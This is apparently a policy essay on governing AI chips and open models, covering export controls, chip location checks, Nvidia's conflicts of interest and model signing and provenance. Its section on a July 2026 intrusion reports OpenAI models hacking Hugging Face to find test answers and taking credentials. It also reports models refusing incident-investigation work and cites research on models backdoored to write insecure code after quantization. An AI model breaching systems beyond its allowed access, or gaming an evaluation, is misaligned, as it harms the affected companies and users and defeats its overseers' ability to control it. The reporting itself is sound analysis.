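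The FTC probably could not impose such a rule unless Congress first passed a law authorizing it. Lee and colleagues write that the agency has required compatibility between competitors' products before, but they give no example. In 2024, a federal court in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on noncompete clauses in employment contracts, holding that the agency had no power to make such binding rules about competition. The agency dropped its appeal the following year.

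The third proposal, public money for maintaining inference software, has fewer legal problems. The US National Science Foundation already runs a program that supports organizations behind open-source projects. Ten full-time engineers at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, far less than a public supercomputer.

Deciding whom to pay is difficult. Hugging Face already employs llama.cpp's core team, so a grant for the same work could save Nvidia money. A grant could instead pay for independent reviewers and for test machines with AMD, Intel and other chips, which volunteers often can't afford. The grant would need to run for many years, because llama.cpp's original company also had funding and still joined Hugging Face.

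## Does a concentrated chip supply help or hinder compute governance?

Competition officials would like more companies to sell AI chips, but officials who want to regulate AI through its hardware have a reason to prefer few sellers, because they can supervise five chipmakers more easily than fifty. However, if most chips come from one company, these regulators may depend on it for the data and engineering they need.

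### Why regulate chips?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for compute governance. It finds computing power easier to govern than the other things AI needs (data, algorithms and skilled people), for four reasons. A data center with thousands of chips is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. A government can keep a chip from someone, whereas anybody can copy an algorithm. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, few companies make them. The paper puts Nvidia's share of data-center GPU design at over 90%. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

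Governments could use control of chips to see who is building powerful AI, steer computing power toward beneficial projects and enforce safety rules. But monitoring could expose private and commercial information, and controls could concentrate power.

### Export controls and customer checks

Export controls are the tool governments use most. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets performance limits for chips, and a seller needs a license to ship anything above them to certain countries. The chipmaker has to classify its products and apply for the licenses. It can also design chips that fall just under the limits, as Nvidia did with the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3.

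A license does little good if the buyer is a front for somebody else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says that many chips pass from Nvidia to server builders such as Dell, and then through distributors to small resellers. Nvidia isn't liable for what a reseller does with a chip unless Nvidia knew that the reseller planned to divert it. But Nvidia can't deliberately avoid finding out, and it must ask questions about a suspicious order.

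For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers identify the buyer's owners, directors and data centers and check them against government blacklists. BIS could also keep a registry of who owns each chip, which would require chipmakers to supply serial numbers.

Someone still has to check that the chips are at their recorded locations. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server builder Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy. Data centers could probably handle removing the chips, since one American center already replaces about 0.45% of its GPUs a year.

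Cloud companies could check their customers too, but as of July 2026 US export rules did not directly cover renting out chips. A Chinese developer who can't buy a chip may be able to use one in Malaysia over the internet. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott complained about this at a hearing on December 3, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate such access.

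### Finding out where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away by fiber, or 1,500 km by radio, so it can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away.

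A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply could mean smuggling or just a bad connection, which makes it hard to set a time limit. If the limit is 30 milliseconds to allow for indirect network routes in the region, a chip in Hong Kong with a direct private line could pass by replying in 26. More servers, closer to the approved data centers, would allow a stricter limit.

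To make this work, the chipmaker has to give each chip a key, protect that key and write firmware (the chip's built-in software) that answers the server. Avellar and Grunewald also expect chipmakers to run the servers. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia takes in $12.5 million in revenue about every 14 minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), citing the same research, puts the total below $1 million over several years.

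Security is a bigger problem than cost. If someone extracted a chip's key, a computer in Singapore could respond to checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the H100's defense against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, so reliable checks may require new chips. A chip also can't respond to checks while it is in a truck or a warehouse.

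### Finding out what a chip did

Attestation is a signed statement, produced by hardware or software, of what ran on a machine or how a file was made. An H100 can already prove that it is a genuine Nvidia chip. Proving what it computed is harder, because the chipmaker would have to either add a tamper-resistant meter or have the chip sign a fingerprint of the program and weights it loaded, and would also have to let outsiders inspect the design. Researchers have proposed several kinds of meter, but they seem much further from use than location checks.

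Governments can instead require developers or cloud companies to report large training runs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A cloud company can estimate the size of a run from its billing records, without seeing the customer's model:

operations = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips.

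An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a customer rents 1,024 of them for 81 days (about 7 million seconds) and they average 40% of peak speed, they do about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations in total. To make this estimate possible, the chipmaker only has to publish accurate speeds.

But the estimate doesn't show whether the customer trained one model, trained fifty or ran a model to answer questions. Customers could also split their work among several clouds, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the clouds share information. Splitting a single large training run would be harder, because its chips need fast links to each other.

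### Nvidia's objections

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. Reber argued that hackers and hostile governments would exploit both. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave the US government a way to read encrypted messages and turned out to have security flaws. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say so, because Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip it made for China.

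Reber's argument is strong against remote enforcement, in which a chip needs a regular signal to keep working. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a government could cut off the signal to a diverted batch of chips. Anyone who gained control of that signal could also shut down the AI used by a hospital or a bank.

The objection to chips that accept commands is much weaker against location checks, because a chip can prove its identity without accepting commands. Proponents also have an answer to privacy concerns. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the location measurement typically shows only which country a chip is in, and that a more advanced chip could confirm that it was in a permitted area without revealing the country. New firmware can still have bugs, but Nvidia already updates its firmware.

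Nvidia has since built a voluntary version, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters at the time whether this could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). A year later, Huang's written testimony to the Senate committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), described it as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". The software might help an honest owner notice a theft, but a smuggler can choose not to install it.

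Nvidia has opposed limits on sales more openly. It attacked the Biden administration's plan to cap chip exports to most countries, and the Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025. Later that year Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia said it already served American customers properly and didn't need a law to make it do so. Congress left the proposal out of the annual defense bill. Although Nvidia opposed the bill, Huang's principles in his testimony included giving America the most advanced chips first.

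### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." This is one person's account, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. But it is plausible, because Nvidia was already developing location checks for its Blackwell chips.

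The bill is close to passing. In July, lawmakers moved to fold it and two other export-control measures into the defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Another of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but as of December 5 it had not passed this one.

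The requirement may turn out to be mild. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets it choose the type, such as timed signals or "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a smuggler could prepare for inspections unless they came at random. The objection is sensible, particularly after the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. The text also applies to chips as they are exported or transferred, so it appears to exclude chips already abroad that stay where they are.

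### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, is the main test of how these controls work in practice. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had broken export rules, according to a joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company's site. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation.

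The Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed stalled after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (YAC News, 2026) adds that after the lawyer called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, investigators had to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The department hasn't said who gave that order.

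EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation: prosecutors asked for the pause. Both explanations could be true. As of November 11, there were no reports of charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed.

In May 2025, Huang told reporters there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. At the December hearing, he conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. That wording follows the legal test for liability, which depends on what the seller knew. It leaves open whether Megaspeed diverted any chips.

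Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's chief executive when the inspectors came. He testified that he never gave her confidential information. Huang, who had made Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face, resigned in November amid the scandal but was Nvidia's chief executive again by the hearing.

### Does it help to have one dominant chipmaker?

The Megaspeed case shows how a concentrated chip supply can help compute governance. One company's decision ended Megaspeed's direct supply within weeks of the government's request for records. If there were many chipmakers, Megaspeed could have tried another. Similarly, a single firmware update from Nvidia could add location checks to a large share of the world's AI chips.

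But investigators had to ask Nvidia for the records, and Nvidia also knows better than anyone what its chips can do. If Foster hadn't worked through the technical details with Nvidia's staff, he might have had only the industry association's word that tracking was infeasible. BIS can't easily match that expertise. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau's 2027 budget, an amount Nvidia earns in under nine hours.

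Nvidia also earns the same on a chip whether the chip stays in Singapore or ends up in Shenzhen. In August 2025, Huang estimated that China could have been a $50 billion market for the company that year. At a 75% margin, that would be $37.5 billion of gross profit, about 3,000 times the highest estimate of the annual cost of running location servers. Nvidia probably resists export limits much more to protect sales than to avoid compliance costs.

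Nvidia's size gives it political access too. Huang told senators that Trump called him twice during his absence. Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return, according to Mollman and Feldman. The White House might consider Nvidia too important for a regulator to punish.

Governments could reduce this dependence without giving up the benefits. Independent auditors could check customer records. A regulator could run its own location servers if Nvidia supplied what is needed to recognize its chips. TSMC could report how many chips it makes for each designer, as a check on the designers' figures. BIS already requires quarterly reports from some chip manufacturers about certain customers.

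Concentration in manufacturing helps compute governance most. If AMD and Google took half of Nvidia's sales, officials would have to get firmware from three companies instead of one, but TSMC would still make nearly all the chips. Governments therefore don't need to protect Nvidia's lead to regulate chips. They would have more trouble with Chinese manufacturers, which have no reason to report to Washington.

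### What open weights change

A developer can estimate the computing needed to train a model before it starts. For each token, each active parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. So

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens.

A model with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs

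6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is the same total as in the cloud company's estimate above. This is realistic for a strong open model. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Both totals fall below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Once the weights are public, nobody has to repeat that work. Fine-tuning the model on 1 billion tokens takes

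6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations,

or 15,000 times fewer. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as an H100 can, would need about 133 hours. If all 32 billion are ordinary weights, one H100 doesn't have enough memory to adjust them all, so a developer would more likely rent eight for about 17 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $270 either way.

Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

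| Activity with the 32-billion-parameter model | Operations | H100s needed | Can chip rules reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 1,024 for 81 days | Yes, through chip sales, location checks and cloud records |
| Answering a billion questions a day, with 1,000 tokens each | 6.4 × 10²² a day | At least 1,850, all year | Yes, but officials would see the host's size and not what people asked |
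| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 8 for 17 hours | Hardly, because it looks like any small rental |
| Writing one answer of 1,000 tokens | 6.4 × 10¹³ | None; a good laptop will do | No |

Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute governance works less well for small deployments, especially when anyone can download the weights, and that cheap further training can make a model less safe. They also recommended leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. A rule strict enough to catch a $270 fine-tuning run would have to cover university laboratories and many small businesses.

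Export controls on chips can make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to train a large model, but the laboratory can download one that an American company has trained and published. The controls can still affect who trains the next open model and limit how many people a restricted company can serve.

### Would owning a hub help?

If Nvidia buys Hugging Face, it will have records of both chip sales and model downloads, and could in principle compare them. For example, investigators would have a reason to look at a data center that never bought an Nvidia chip but keeps downloading huge models in NVFP4, the format for Nvidia's newest chips. The data center might be renting its hardware legally, or it might have smuggled chips.

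I wouldn't expect this to catch many smugglers, though.

A company can download a model once, through an address in another country, and copy it to any number of machines. Developers in mainland China, whom the export rules mostly target, can already get models from ModelScope and unofficial mirrors. The download logs would mainly cover people who aren't evading the rules, and would be more useful to Nvidia's sales team than to BIS.

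The purchase would also deepen Nvidia's conflict of interest. Officials considering limits on open models will want to know who downloads them and what hardware they run on. Nvidia would have the best data on both questions, but strict limits would reduce its chip sales. Huang has already testified to senators that open models are important to America's freedom to innovate and help researchers make AI safer. He may be right, but after the purchase he would be giving that advice while his company owned the main platform for downloading them.

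Without published download totals, a government would rely on Nvidia alone to report where the chips are, what they can do and which models people run on them. Requiring Nvidia to publish those totals, one of the possible merger conditions, would reduce that dependence.

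## Can anyone check where an open model came from?

Records of which models people download are useful only if the files match their labels. Somebody may have altered a file labeled as a 4-bit version of Qwen before it reached the user.

Checking a model's provenance means finding out whether the file is the one the publisher released, which earlier model it came from, and what its developer trained it on. Cryptography can verify the file almost perfectly, and statistical tests can often identify the parent model. Users mostly have to rely on what the developer says about the training data.

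### Is this the file the publisher released?

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Changing one weight in a 14 GB file changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file. If a user's copy has the same hash, the file downloaded correctly. But an intruder who replaced the file on the hub could also replace the displayed hash.

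Model signing solves this because the publisher's secret key never has to be stored on the hub. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter example model consists of three weight files, a configuration file and a vocabulary file.

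1. The signing program computes a hash for each of the five files.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. Each entry also gives the file's path, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, so nobody can swap two files unnoticed.
3. It uses the developer's private key to produce one signature for the whole manifest.
4. The developer uploads the signature as a separate file next to the model.
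5. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the five hashes and compares them with the manifest.

The user still has to know which public key is the developer's, and developers sometimes lose or leak their private keys. Sigstore, a free signing service, addresses these problems with keys that last only a few minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the developer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public list that nobody can edit unnoticed. Users can check the signature years later, and a company that watches the log can spot a model that a rogue employee signed in its name.

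Version 1.0 of the signing software came out in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) shows that two of the project's three co-leads worked at Nvidia and the third at HiddenLayer, a security company. HiddenLayer reports that Nvidia's NGC and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard. Nvidia began signing its own models on NGC in 2025. The software is still young, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, is labelled "alpha".

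Hugging Face lets developers sign their uploads with their own keys but doesn't require it. A hub could also use the OpenSSF software to sign unsigned models as they arrive. That signature would show that the file hadn't changed since the upload, but not who made it.

A model with a valid signature can still be unsafe. In May 2026, HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that posed as an OpenAI release and installed software that stole data. The hostile code was in files alongside the weights, according to Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI*, so storing the weights as safetensors would not have protected users. Six other repositories used almost the same code. Hugging Face showed 244,000 downloads for the fake, but Claw Times notes that the attackers may have inflated this number, since most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository looked automatically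 created.

The attackers could have signed their files under a name of their own. A hub that marked models only as "signed" would have made the fake look more trustworthy. Users need to see who signed a model, and the hub still needs to scan it for malware.

### What happens when somebody converts the file

Suppose a repackager converts the signed example model into a 4-bit GGUF file. The conversion program rounds the weights and packs everything into one 3.9 GB file. The new file's hash matches none of the five in the manifest, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it, and checking the signature can't show whether the file is an honest conversion or a forgery.

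This affects everyone who downloads a repackaged model. Developers could sign their own conversions, but they leave most of that work to others. The alternative is for the repackager to sign a statement that links the two files:

| Entry in the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Hash of the developer's signed manifest |
| Program | The exact version of llama.cpp's conversion tools |
| Settings | 4 bits per weight, in blocks of 32 |
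| Output | Hash of the 3.9 GB GGUF file |

The user checks the developer's signature on the original manifest, the repackager's signature on the statement, and the hash of the GGUF file, without having to download the 14 GB original.

People who download a converted model have to trust the repackager unless somebody repeats the conversion. Simple 4-bit rounding should give the same result every time, so anyone with the original files and the same program can make the GGUF file again and compare hashes. This needs only an ordinary computer, and one person can publish the result so that others don't have to repeat the work. Some better methods use sample text to decide which weights need the most careful rounding, so the repackager has to publish that text too for others to repeat the conversion. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly, because accelerators often add numbers in a slightly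 different order each time, which changes the rounding errors.

The OpenSSF format has a section for extra notes that might hold such a statement, but Maruseac and colleagues said support for it was still to come. Sigstore also called trusted provenance "a future step".

Even a perfect conversion record cannot show that the converted model is safe. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues showed that a malicious developer could train a model to behave normally at full precision but write insecure code once somebody had converted it to a compressed GGUF version. Every hash and signature would be correct, and the repackager would have done nothing wrong. Safety testers therefore need to test the compressed versions that people run.

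### Which model did it come from?

Uploaders can name a "base model" on each Hugging Face model page, and the site uses these entries to draw family trees. In August 2025, only 29.6% of the site's 1.92 million models named one, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). Some of the others have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, so the figure doesn't show how many entries are missing. But the gaps were bad enough that Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators $25 an hour to record details such as parentage for the 2,875 most popular models they studied.

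*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) used software to infer entries missing from uploaders' records. It found 155 patterns of reuse, 86 of which did not appear in the original records. These figures count types of reuse, so they don't show what share of models have unrecorded parents. Filling in the missing entries raised the share of incompatible license patterns only from 34.8% to 36.8%. Most of the license conflicts were already visible in the original records and remained unfixed.

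Licenses should provide a second way to trace a model's origin. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses let people reuse a model freely, but anyone who passes it on must include the license text and keep the copyright notices. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models labeled with such licenses and found that 95.8% lacked the full license text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, while 74.2% of the GitHub applications that used the models had both. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications kept its notice.

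The sample included only models with named training datasets and real applications, so the average model on the site is probably worse. Jewitt and colleagues warn that users may not have the legal rights they think they have. When a document is missing, people lose a name that would have helped them trace the model, though the label may still be correct.

When records don't show where a model came from, a checker can compare its weights with those of other models. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights have little in common. But a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's.

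Someone could try to hide a model's origin by reordering its internal units, which moves the weights around without changing what the model does. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses spectral measures, which describe a whole grid of weights and stay the same if someone reorders its rows or columns. *modelDNA* (2026) compares samples of the weights and also tries to identify which models were combined in a merge.

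A similarity score for two models means little unless the tester also shows how similar unrelated models are, as a dispute over one of Huawei's models illustrates. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI measured how much the weights varied from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's model. Huawei denied this, and defenders of Pangu replied that the same measure gives high correlations for unrelated models too.

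*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) turns that comparison into a test that needs only the models' outputs. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected child and a set of unrelated models. If the child gives the same next token as the suspected parent on 60% of prompts, while the unrelated models match the child on 35–45%, the extra agreement suggests that the child came from the suspected parent. A 42% match with the suspected parent would be inconclusive.

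On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the matches this test reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. Those are good results for investigating a particular accusation, but searching a whole hub is harder. Suppose a test catches 85% of true parents and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If a hub compares a new upload with 1,000 possible parents, only one of them genuine, it should expect about

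999 × 0.01 ≈ 10

false matches, and an 85% chance of finding the right one among them.

Tests on outputs are the only option when a company runs a model on its own servers and keeps the weights private. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that these tests are clearly less reliable than tests on weights, because outputs vary more. But they are improving. In *SetPrint* (2026), Han, Kang and colleagues make small changes to each prompt and compare how two models' answers change. On LeaFBench, a standard benchmark for this task, their method consistently beat earlier methods that also need no training.

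Most of these results come from models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes attacks that defeated ten recent schemes for proving who owns a model, while leaving the model useful. A developer can also train a new model on another model's answers, which copies some of the older model's abilities without copying its weights. If two models are similar, one may have come from the other, or both from a third. Dates and signed records are better than statistics for determining which happened.

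### What was it trained on?

Nobody can extract a list of training documents from a finished model, so users depend on what the developer discloses. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with disclosed training data made up 39% of downloads in 2025, about half their share in 2022.

Part of the fall comes from a change in what people download. In the earlier period, about three-quarters of downloads were of models that search or classify text and images, and models averaged only 217 million parameters. Developers could often train these on a few well-known public datasets. Developers of large chatbots train them on trillions of tokens, much of it copyrighted text from the web, and have legal and commercial reasons not to disclose the sources. Individual developers may therefore have become more or less secretive than the trend suggests, but users still know less about the data behind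 the models they download.

Jewitt and colleagues found that 7.1% of models named a training dataset in the hub's own records. This is far below 39% mainly because the lower figure counts every model equally, including the many that hardly anyone downloads.

To confirm that Olmo 3's published data produced its weights, an outsider would have to repeat the $2.75 million training run, and the new weights still wouldn't match exactly. A cheaper check is possible if the developer publishes copies of the model saved during training, as Ai2 does. The outsider can start from one copy, train on the stated data for 1% of the run, and see whether the result is close to the next copy. This costs about $27,500 and would catch a developer who had invented the data for that stretch, but it could easily miss a few documents left off the list.

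Recording the data during training avoids most of this work. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) lists several research tools that do this. For example, AIBoMGen signs a record of the datasets, software and resulting files. AICert ties similar records to a hardware key, so users would again depend on whoever supplies the hardware. None of these tools can help with a model that has already been trained.

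An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a standard, software-readable list of a model's datasets, license, parent model and known limitations. A hospital could use AIBOMs to find every program that contains a model with a newly discovered flaw. Erfan and colleagues used a free tool to generate AIBOMs for all 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The required fields were always complete, but the fields on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were often weak or empty.

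The complete fields aren't very informative, because the tool creates most of that basic structure itself. The empty ones are more informative, though some developers may have given the details in a form the tool didn't recognize. An AIBOM made this way also repeats whatever the developer wrote, so if the model page names the wrong parent, the AIBOM will too.

### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, were responsible.

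Hugging Face's fuller account of July 27, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The models reached internal systems, including the ones that hold Hugging Face's source code. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test. (A report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted three partial datasets, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*.)

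According to OpenAI's technical report in August, its models ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also found working credentials for 14 users' accounts, which let them upload files.

Neither company has reported any altered model files. On July 16, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and had checked that its published software was clean. According to the later account, the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models or packages. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that the absence of an unauthorized release doesn't show that the intruder lacked the access to make one.

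The assurance is plausible, since the models were searching for test answers and changing anyone's weights would not obviously have helped. But outsiders had to rely largely on the hacked company's word for it. If the publishers had signed their models, any user could have checked a file without relying on Hugging Face's logs. People who had downloaded a model before July could still compare the old hash with the new one, which is a good reason to keep a record of hashes.

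Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened its controls. It also improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, and advised users to replace their access tokens. Red Sky Alliance reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Hugging Face's July 16 list of fixes doesn't include model signing.

OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype, and promised tighter isolation, more monitoring of what its models do, better alignment and a faster response to incidents. It needs to respond faster, because it first detected suspicious activity connected to the intrusion on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

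Hugging Face also needed an open model for its investigation. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

### One hub or several?

A dominant hub like Hugging Face could bring signatures to nearly everyone at once. It could start with the 44,000 or so repositories that account for nearly all its downloads. Its download library could check each signature automatically and warn the user if one was missing or wrong. Some popular models are years old and may no longer have a publisher willing to sign them, so Hugging Face would have to sign those itself and label them differently.

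The automatic check is essential. PyPI, the main site for Python software, stopped accepting an older kind of signature in 2023 after an audit found that users could meaningfully verify only 36% of the keys from the previous three years. Few people had noticed the problem because hardly anyone was checking the signatures.

But a single hub is also a single point of failure, and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would add a conflict of interest. Nvidia could decide which accounts count as official, which signing services the site accepts and what warning users see next to an unsigned model, though it still couldn't forge Alibaba's signature. It would also apply those rules to its own Nemotron models, several of which openly build on Llama or Qwen. If Alibaba thought one of them gave Qwen too little credit, it would have to complain to Nvidia.

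An independent transparency log would limit this power. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, repeatedly, until a single hash represents the whole list. To prove that a model is on the list, the log supplies one neighboring hash for each level of pairing. For 3 million models, that means 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, since 2²² is about 4.2 million. Outside monitors keep the old top-level hashes and use them to check that the log has only added entries, so they would notice if the operator deleted or changed one.

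A log doesn't store the models, so it's no help if the hub goes offline or removes one. For that, somebody needs to keep copies elsewhere:

| Problem | Publisher's signature | Independent log | Several mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes a file on the hub | Users who check will notice | Adds a public record of the original hash | Copies differ, but users can't tell which is right |
| Someone signs a model with a stolen identity | No help | The publisher can notice if it watches the log | Little help |
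| The hub gives one user a different file | Notices an unsigned change | Exposes the file if users accept only logged signatures | Helps if the user compares copies |
| The hub fails or removes a model | No help | No help | Users can get it elsewhere |
| The developer lies about its training data | No help | Preserves the claim for later checks | No help |

A mirror doesn't protect against tampering if it copies every change automatically. One that updated hourly would have copied any altered model long before Hugging Face detected the July intrusion. Mirrors should keep old versions and check signatures before accepting new ones. Alibaba's ModelScope already has separate copies of many models, but Alibaba has the same conflict of interest that Nvidia would have.

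The log is cheaper and protects better against a biased hub, while mirrors matter more for keeping models available. CNCF (2025) is developing ModelPack, a neutral standard for packaging models, which would make it easier to move them between hubs. A university group or public computing center could keep copies of the busiest repositories and avoid most of the bandwidth costs by opening them to the public only when the main hub failed or a file's signature was invalid.

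## Can safety requirements be enforced on openly distributed models?

A valid signature shows that a model is the one its developer released, but doesn't show that the model is safe. To reduce the danger, a law has to make somebody responsible for it. The candidates are the developer, anyone who modifies the model, the hub, the company that rents out the chips, and the deployer (the business that puts the model to use), but each controls only its own copies.

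| Who | Main duties in late 2026 | Who is liable for a breach | Power over copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU: copyright policy and data summary, plus safety duties for the largest models. California: published safety plans for the largest models | The developer | None |
| Modifier | EU: document the changes, but only after a very large modification | The modifier | None |
| Hub | EU: remove illegal files once it knows about them | The hub, if it ignores a valid notice | None, though it can block new uploads |
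| Compute provider | No specific duty to check the safety of customers' models | Usually the customer | None |
| Deployer | EU: tell people they are talking to an AI and mark generated content; more for high-risk uses from December 2027 | The deployer | None |

### Developers

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which under the Commission's guidelines include most models that generate text, speech, images or video and were trained using more than 10²³ operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must keep technical records for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU also need a representative there.

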